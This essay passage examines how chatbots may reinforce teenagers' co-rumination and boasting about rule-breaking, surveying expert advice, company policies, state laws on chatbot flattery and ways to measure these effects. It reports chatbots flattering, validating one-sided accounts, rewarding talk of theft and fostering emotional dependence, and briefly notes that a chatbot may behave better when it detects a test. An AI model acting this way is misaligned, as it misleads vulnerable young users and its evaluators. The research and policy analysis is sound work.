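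A chatbot can keep listening while it looks for a person the teenager could talk to. That person need not be a close friend, and might be a teacher, a helpline volunteer or someone in the same club. For an isolated teenager, the next step may be to practise one sentence to say to that person, with the chatbot's help. The objection does limit the rule, because a chatbot should stop suggesting the adults at home if the teenager has tried them and they made things worse.

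A chatbot may also misjudge who is in the right, because it has heard only one side and the forum test suggests that its judgement may be poor. A chatbot trained to disagree more would more often disagree with users who are in the right. If the classmate has been bullying the girl for a year, asking her to consider the classmate's feelings could persuade her that the bullying is her own fault.

This seems to me the hardest of the objections, and asking questions answers only part of it.

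When the chatbot has the facts wrong, asking questions does less harm than giving verdicts, because the girl can reply that the classmate has done this for months. If she says something like that, or mentions threats, violence or an adult's misconduct, the chatbot should stop being even-handed and help her get protection.

### What experts recommend

Neugnot-Cerioli, who works at Everyone.AI, drew on consultations with specialists in adolescence, a two-day workshop with companies and child experts, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. The experts worried particularly about unconditional validation, prolonged engagement and emotional intimacy with no specific purpose. They had more confidence in chatbots with a clear purpose that build teenagers' skills and encourage contact with other people.

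They argue that when a friend disagrees or takes offence, the teenager discovers that an expectation was wrong, which prompts them to revise a belief or try to repair the friendship. A chatbot that validates everything removes this friction. This is why a chatbot should bring in the classmate's view but shouldn't settle the whole quarrel for the girl.

Neugnot-Cerioli recommends judging a chatbot by its behavior instead of its product type, because a general assistant can become a companion in private. The experts' agreement is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm the studies, because the contributors include Thao Ha, Sameer Hinduja and Pilyoung Kim, whose own research raised several of the same concerns. Consultations also can't show whether the advice works.

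### What companies do for minors

OpenAI has changed more than most companies. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy toward any user. The new principles do concern response style, and encouraging offline relationships resembles the rule about friends and adults.

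In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which uses an account's activity to estimate whether its owner is under 18. The protections for accounts flagged as under 18 mostly restrict content, such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual or violent role-play. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August, comes closer to addressing the mechanism of co-rumination, because Common Sense Media's testers found few of the follow-up questions that prolong a conversation.

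Character.AI restricted access by ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 and offering them guided stories instead. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Such measures can prevent a character from rewarding a boy's boasts, at least if the company knows his age, but they don't change how a general assistant replies to the same boasts.

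### What the laws require

American states have passed most of the relevant laws. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July. Most proposals include notices that the chatbot isn't human, protocols for suicide and self-harm, and limits on sexual content for minors. A chatbot could meet all of these requirements and still respond with laughter whenever an adolescent talks about stealing.

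California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one such law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors: telling them that they are talking to AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking measures against sexually explicit material. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), SB 243 lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in the Washington and Oregon laws. Newer laws regulate what a chatbot may say more closely.

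| Law | Start date | Limits on response style | Other main duties for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None on praise or agreement | AI notices, break reminders, crises, sexual content |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Excessive praise | Hourly AI notices, crises, sexual content |
| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Flattery or sycophancy | Age checks, self-harm, sexual content |
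| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | July 2027 for most duties | Disproportionate praise or flattery, encouraging emotional reliance | Time and memory limits, crises, risk assessments |

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that passed the House, bars excessive praise only when it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Praise for a clever theft might fall outside that wording if the company did not design it for either purpose. The House version also bars chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists excessive praise among the practices that the final law prohibits.

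New York's law has the most direct wording. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild described it as prohibiting outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with under-18s, and outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions. The ban on personal opinions could affect how a chatbot objects. Saying "I don't find that funny" might break it, but telling the boy that a shop assistant could get into trouble probably wouldn't. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can sue developers, and that penalties could include damages and shutting a chatbot down.

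Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, is the most detailed. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Companies must also try to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, discouraging children from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult, or claiming to have a special understanding of a child. The last of these seems to cover ChatGPT's message to Adam about his brother.

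A draft from June would have barred "excessively sycophantic" replies instead. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires when the main purpose or effect is to increase engagement. The final wording doesn't require proof of a link with engagement, so it should be easier to enforce. But flattery is only one kind of validation. "She was obviously trying to humiliate you" takes the girl's side without praising her, so the final rule may not cover it.

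Neither invented conversation clearly breaks Adam's Law. The law covers encouragement of self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating and serious harm to others, but theft is not on its list. A chatbot could avoid praising the boy and still ask how he got past the guard. The girl could retell her quarrel for 20 minutes every night and stay well within the default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day. The law also defines psychological harm as severe and reasonably foreseeable, while the average harm from co-rumination is probably modest and builds up slowly.

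Adam's Law may get in the way of a design rule because, by default, it prevents a chatbot from using a child's earlier conversations in later ones. This should stop a one-sided account of the quarrel from shaping every later reply, but it could also stop the chatbot from noticing that the fourteen-year-old has raised the quarrel for the third time. For users of 16 and over, companies may leave memory on if they have controls against reinforcing or extending conversations on risky topics. The law doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so a company might argue that it can also keep a simple count of how often younger users return to a topic. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that.

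The act also has gaps in timing and coverage. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of its own duties do not begin until July. Companies with revenue below $500 million a year are exempt from the independent audits until 2032. These probably include the makers of Replika and Nomi, which did badly in the extremism tests.

Courts may also have to decide how far a state can regulate the way a chatbot talks to users. JCOTS notes a continuing debate over whether the US Constitution protects chatbots' output as speech and whether users have a right to receive it. A ban on flattery looks more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a time limit, because it restricts the words themselves. Congress had passed no chatbot law when the commission reported in August. The House had passed the KIDS Act, but its chatbot rules cover AI notices, crisis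 resources and break reminders, not response style.

For Virginia, the commission recommends that companies provide a default model with limited sycophancy and make features such as follow-on questions opt-in. Of all these proposals, the opt-in one addresses co-rumination most directly, since a friend keeps the talk going mostly by asking for more. But it would treat every follow-on question alike, so the girl would have to opt in whether the chatbot was going to ask what she wanted things to be like by Sunday or ask her again what "whatever" meant.

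## How could these effects be measured in a chatbot?

Researchers could code chatbot conversations much as they code conversations between friends, then run experiments to test whether the differences they find change how teenagers feel and behave. The coding could begin now because it doesn't require teenage participants. The experiments would be harder, because detecting a small effect would take about 800 teenagers who regularly confide in chatbots, and far more if most participants rarely do.

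### Coding reactions to rule-breaking

When van de Bongardt and colleagues filmed friends talking about sex, two coders scored each friend separately for deviant talk, normative talk, and reinforcement of each. They used transcripts to code the words and videos to code the smiles and gestures. For ten randomly chosen participants whom both had coded, their agreement ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

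Coders would label each of the user's messages as rule-breaking or normative, and each of the chatbot's replies as rewarding, neutral or discouraging. Asking the boy with amusement how he got past the guard would count as rewarding, while pointing out that a shop assistant could get into trouble would count as discouraging. The researchers would then compare how often the chatbot rewarded messages about rule-breaking with how often it rewarded all other messages.

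Suppose one chatbot rewards 90% of messages about rule-breaking and 90% of other messages, while another rewards 40% and 20%. The first would score worse on most tests of sycophancy, but only the second shows the differential reinforcement that deviancy training requires. Researchers should also report how often each chatbot discourages rule-breaking, since a boy may turn to a chatbot to avoid objections.

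Detecting a small difference requires many messages. If a chatbot rewards 60% of 200 messages about rule-breaking and 50% of 200 other messages, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is also about ten points. With 1,000 messages of each kind, the margin falls to about four points.

The test messages should come in pairs that differ only in topic, with the same length, jokes and punctuation. In a second set, the boy should sound more excited about theft than about maths, as he probably would in a real conversation. If the gap appears only in the second set, the chatbot is responding to his excitement rather than to the topic, but he still gets the same reward for talking about theft.

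A reward rate is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *The Role of Classmates’ Modeling and Reinforcement*, pairs of pupils discussed short written situations for five minutes each, such as one pupil throwing paper at another who is trying to work. Researchers could give a chatbot the same situations and compare its reactions with the pupils’.

### Coding talk about problems

*Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* describes the coding scheme for a Dutch trial of a programme for girls who co-ruminate. Each pair of friends gets 16 minutes to discuss their problems and may change the subject if they finish early. Coders divide the talk into single thoughts and mark which ones concern a problem. They then sort the listener's responses into ten categories, such as support, questions, advice, humour and changing the subject,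 and time how long the pair spends on each problem.

That scheme needs finer categories for coding a chatbot's replies. It puts all questions in one category, whether they lead the girl back to the quarrel or away from it. It also treats changing the subject as a negative response, although distraction may help a girl who has already described the quarrel several times. The codes below separate replies that prolong dwelling on a problem from replies that might end it.

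| Code | Example of a reply to the girl | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | "Take me through her message again." | Dwelling |
| Speculation | "Maybe she wanted everyone to see it." | Dwelling |
| Focus on bad feelings | "How humiliated do you feel now?" | Dwelling |
| Encouragement to go on | "I'm listening. What else?" | Dwelling |
| Problem-solving | "What could you say to her before Saturday?" | Moving on |
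| New perspective | "Could she have been annoyed about something else?" | Moving on |

In a first conversation about a quarrel, a chatbot should give some of the replies in the top four rows, because going straight to solutions would make it a poor listener. The better measure is how it replies when the girl returns to the quarrel with nothing new to report.

The Dutch researchers count the total number of each type of response instead of its share, because they theorize that the number of times a girl hears it is what matters. Chatbot researchers should report both. A chatbot that encourages dwelling on problems in half of its replies does so five times in a conversation with 10 replies and a hundred times in one with 200.

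### How long a problem lasts in conversation

Suppose that after each turn about a problem, there is a probability p that the next turn stays on it. Every run has at least one turn, and with probability p it continues as if it were starting again. The average length L is therefore

L = 1 + pL, which gives L = 1 / (1 − p)

If p, the chance that the conversation stays on the problem for another turn, is 80%, the average run is 5 turns. At 90% it is 10, and at 95% it is 20. A follow-up question that raises p from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the average number of turns spent on the problem, whereas a rise from 50% to 60% adds only half a turn.

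A constant p means that the girl is as likely to continue after her fifteenth turn as after her first. It assumes that she doesn't tire, run out of things to say, or get drawn in as the conversation goes on. Granic and Dishion found that some friends' bouts of deviant talk grew longer, which is a reason to doubt that p is constant, since it must have risen for those friends.

Pooling different users can also make p seem to rise when it doesn't. If half of the girls have a p of 0.5 and half have a p of 0.95, 73% of them go on after the first turn. By the sixth turn, most of the girls less inclined to dwell have left, and 93% of those remaining go on. A researcher might conclude that the chatbot had drawn them in, although no girl's p had changed. Comparing early and late turns by the same girl, over several conversations, avoids this mistake.

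Short tests hide much of the difference between chatbots. If a test ends after five turns, runs that would average 5 and 10 turns appear to average 3.4 and 4.1. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating p from every turn at which a run could have continued, instead of averaging the lengths of runs that the test cut off.

### What existing benchmarks score

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that researchers give to many models. Some benchmarks for young users score only single replies. Jiao and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, used 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and rated how well models refused. Most items in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) are also single prompts, though it adds 100 four-turn conversations. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, combined single prompts with simulated conversations,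 but for children aged 7 to 11.

Other benchmarks follow conversations but focus on crises. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, for which clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), simulated users with suicidal thoughts refused outside help up to ten times, and the researchers counted how many refusals it took before a chatbot stopped recommending that help. A test of co-rumination could similarly count how many times a girl can retell a quarrel before the chatbot does something other than ask for more details.

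The closest benchmark for teenagers is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbot configurations and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its 22 criteria include endorsing violence and encouraging emotional dependence, but none covers going back over a problem or reacting more warmly to a boast about theft than to other news. KORA, a child-safety benchmark for ages 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, also uses simulated conversations and scores them for 26 risks.

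Mock and colleagues' method would suit both peer effects well. They copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. Chatbots given no instructions about teenage users failed the criterion on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. With such instructions, the gap was 1.6 points. Researchers could have the boy mention the theft in one copy and the maths test in the other, or have the girl return with news in one copy and without news in the other.

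Benchmarks for sycophancy and companionship offer another approach. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored sycophancy separately from whether the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings. Instructing one model to prioritize accuracy cut its sycophancy failures from 64% to 7% but raised its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings from 6% to 42%. A test of sycophancy alone would have counted that as an improvement.

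*CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots reinforce attachment and dependency as a simulated user grows more reliant on them. *CompanionBench* (2026) marks chatbots down for promising to always be there and for cold, bureaucratic refusals. Either could identify a chatbot that fosters closeness with a teenager, which is only part of co-rumination.

| Benchmark | Simulated users | Length | What it scores |
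|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Afroogh | Ages 7–17 | Single replies | Refusal of harmful requests |
| *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* | Chinese adolescents | Single replies or four turns | Safety and helpfulness in ten areas |
| Arif and colleagues | Ages 7–11 | Single replies and conversations | Safety suited to the child's age |
| Mpathic's suicide test | People at risk of suicide | 10–15 turns | Crisis responses |
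| *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* | People with suicidal thoughts | Up to ten refusals, then a new topic | Persistence in recommending help |
| Mock and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | Up to 20 exchanges | Crises, medical limits, dependence |
| KORA | Ages 10–12 and 13–17 | Conversations | 26 child-safety risks |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | No set age group | Five exchanges | Sycophancy and response to feelings |
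| *CoMPASS* | People growing attached or reliant | Early, middle and late stages | Reinforcement of attachment and dependency |

Longer conversations reveal more than single replies. A risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) found that good single replies to teenagers masked failures later in the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the sycophantic failures their grader cited came after the first reply, but four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would already give 80%.

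*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested AI therapists on simulated patients, some of whom went into severe crises. The researchers read the transcripts of those crises and attributed them mainly to what they called co-rumination, because the AI kept elaborating the patients' bleak metaphors. This suggests that readers can recognize the pattern in a chatbot's replies, but it can't show that the pattern harms people, since the patients were programs.

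### Simulated teenagers and AI graders

Researchers can use a simulated teenager to test how a chatbot responds, but not to measure how a conversation affects a real teenager, such as whether they enjoy a laugh or lose sleep afterward. The simulation's instructions also largely determine whether it keeps talking about a problem, so a realistic p and bout lengths have to come from real users.

Clinicians rated messages from the simulator that Mock and colleagues chose as "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No adolescents checked the messages. Clinicians know how teenagers talk in a clinic, which may differ from how they boast to a chatbot.

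Most of these benchmarks use another AI model to grade the replies, and its accuracy can look better than it is. Mock and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three clinicians in 91% of cases, but in most of those cases the criterion didn't apply. For replies that both the grader and the majority had rated, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with each other across all the ratings was 0.55.

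The low agreement between people is the bigger problem, since it leaves a grader with no firm standard to match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Results Speak* that human agreement on qualities such as empathy levels off at about 0.45. They also warn that an AI grader trained much like the chatbot can't check it independently. Van de Bongardt and colleagues' coders agreed far more closely, though the statistics aren't strictly comparable. It is probably easier to judge whether a friend rewarded a remark than whether a reply was empathetic, which is a good reason to prefer narrow codes like those of the peer researchers.

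Even a fairly accurate grader can mislead if its errors depend on the topic. Suppose a chatbot rewards half of the messages on every topic. If the grader spots 90% of the rewarding replies about school but only 70% of those about theft, the reward rates will appear to be 45% and 35%. The chatbot will seem to reward talk about school more often, even though the true rates are equal. Human coders therefore need to check the grader separately on each kind of talk.

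A chatbot might also behave better if it detects that a conversation is a test. Researchers could look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that some models produce before they reply, though this reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer. A stronger check is to compare reward rates in the test with rates in real conversations that teenagers have agreed to share. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages, so coding real conversations on a large scale is possible.

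Tests should also use the product that teenagers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between ChatGPT's ordinary interface and the direct connection that most automated tests use. Results through the direct connection also reversed within two months, so one test at launch isn't enough. Developers shouldn't train a chatbot on the test's grader. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that it would learn to satisfy the grader's reading of the rules, which is different from behaving well.

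### An experiment with teenagers

The most informative study would randomly assign teenagers to versions of one chatbot that differ only in response style. A university ethics board approved Kim and colleagues' comparison of response styles with 11-to-15-year-olds, but those participants read two short transcripts, which is much less risky than talking to a chatbot for a school term.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot's warmth shapes what teenagers talk about without building one that favours talk of rule-breaking. One version could respond with equal warmth to everything, and the other could respond coolly to boasts about rule-breaking and warmly to other subjects. If the second version doesn't shift teenagers' talk towards those other subjects, there is less reason to fear that a chatbot that favoured the boasts would shift it towards rule-breaking. The researchers could also independently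 vary whether the chatbot keeps asking about a repeated problem or guides the teenager towards a next step, so that each participant contributes to both comparisons.

The researchers should code a sample of conversations to confirm that the versions differed. They should measure talk, offences, depressive symptoms and friendships before, during and after the trial, and again a year later.

Teenagers and their parents would both need to consent, and either should be able to withdraw without giving a reason. Every version of the chatbot must handle emergencies equally well, with a clinician on call. Participants should know in advance which disclosures the researchers would have to report. Boys might describe real thefts, so the records would also need legal protection.

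The trial needs stopping rules for individuals as well as for the whole study. The Dutch trial's depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 56, and a score of 12 or more is clinically relevant. A teenager who reaches 12 could get a call from a clinician, who would decide whether the teenager should stop. An independent board should compare the groups at set times and end the trial if one is clearly doing worse. The board's threshold has to allow for repeated checks, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

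### How many teenagers?

For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, requires 392 teenagers in each group, or 784 in all. If a fifth of recruits drop out, the researchers need to recruit 980. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires four times as many.

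Adjusting for earlier symptoms can reduce the number of participants needed. In the two-month Belgian study of co-brooding, earlier depression and friendship quality accounted for 60% of the variation in later depression. If the same were true in a chatbot trial, 157 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2. Symptoms change more over a year, so the adjustment would reduce the sample size less in a longer trial.

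Recruiting the right teenagers matters even more. Suppose the effect is 0.2 among those who regularly confide in a chatbot, but only one participant in ten does so. The average effect is then 0.02, and each group needs 39,200 people. The Dutch trial selects girls who already co-ruminate a lot, and a chatbot trial should likewise select teenagers who already tell a chatbot about their problems or boast to it.

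### Diaries and cohorts

A daily diary study can track teenagers' moods and experiences between conversations with a chatbot. Each evening, teenagers would record whether they had gone over an old problem with a chatbot that day, how they felt, and what else had happened. Researchers would compare each teenager's mood on days with such conversations with the same teenager's mood on other days, so lasting differences between teenagers, such as having parents who argue, could not explain the result.

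A bad day could still cause both the conversation and a low mood the next morning. To deal with this, the chatbot could guide the girl towards a plan on randomly chosen evenings and follow her lead on the others. This design might still miss a habit of thought that carries over from one evening to the next.

Diaries demand a lot of participants, and the Dutch trial pays pairs of friends €2.50 for each week in which both complete their entries on at least six days. Diaries also work only with frequent users. Young people in Aura's records typically sought support so rarely that a four-week diary might miss it.

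Delinquency takes longer to develop, so studying it requires following a cohort of teenagers for years. Researchers should start before most of the cohort confide in chatbots, and ask about friendships and offences as well as mood. Malamut and Andrews asked pupils four questions about how they discussed problems with each classmate they named. These questions are a useful starting point, and with slight rewording they could cover chatbots too. The 22% of pupils who named no classmate would be especially interesting, because they might confide only in a chatbot.

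A cohort must also be large enough to detect small effects. Their study of 579 pupils could reliably detect only standardized effects of about 0.15 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 people, and detecting one of 0.05 takes more than 3,000.

The Arizona State study of 300 adolescents and their romantic partners will be smaller but more detailed. ASU News reports that the National Institute of Mental Health is funding it, and that the researchers will look at mental health and school achievement as well as relationships. They will use data from the teenagers' phones over 18 months, so the results won't depend on what the teenagers remember.

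The study should be able to show whether a teenager turns to a chatbot before or after a relationship deteriorates. In a simple comparison of 300 couples, it could reliably detect correlations of about 0.16 or more. Measuring the same couple repeatedly should reveal smaller changes.

The study won't randomize chatbot use, so it can't establish cause and effect. It also leaves out teenagers without a partner, some of whom may be the loneliest users. To test for co-rumination or deviancy training, the researchers would need to code the chatbots' replies as well.
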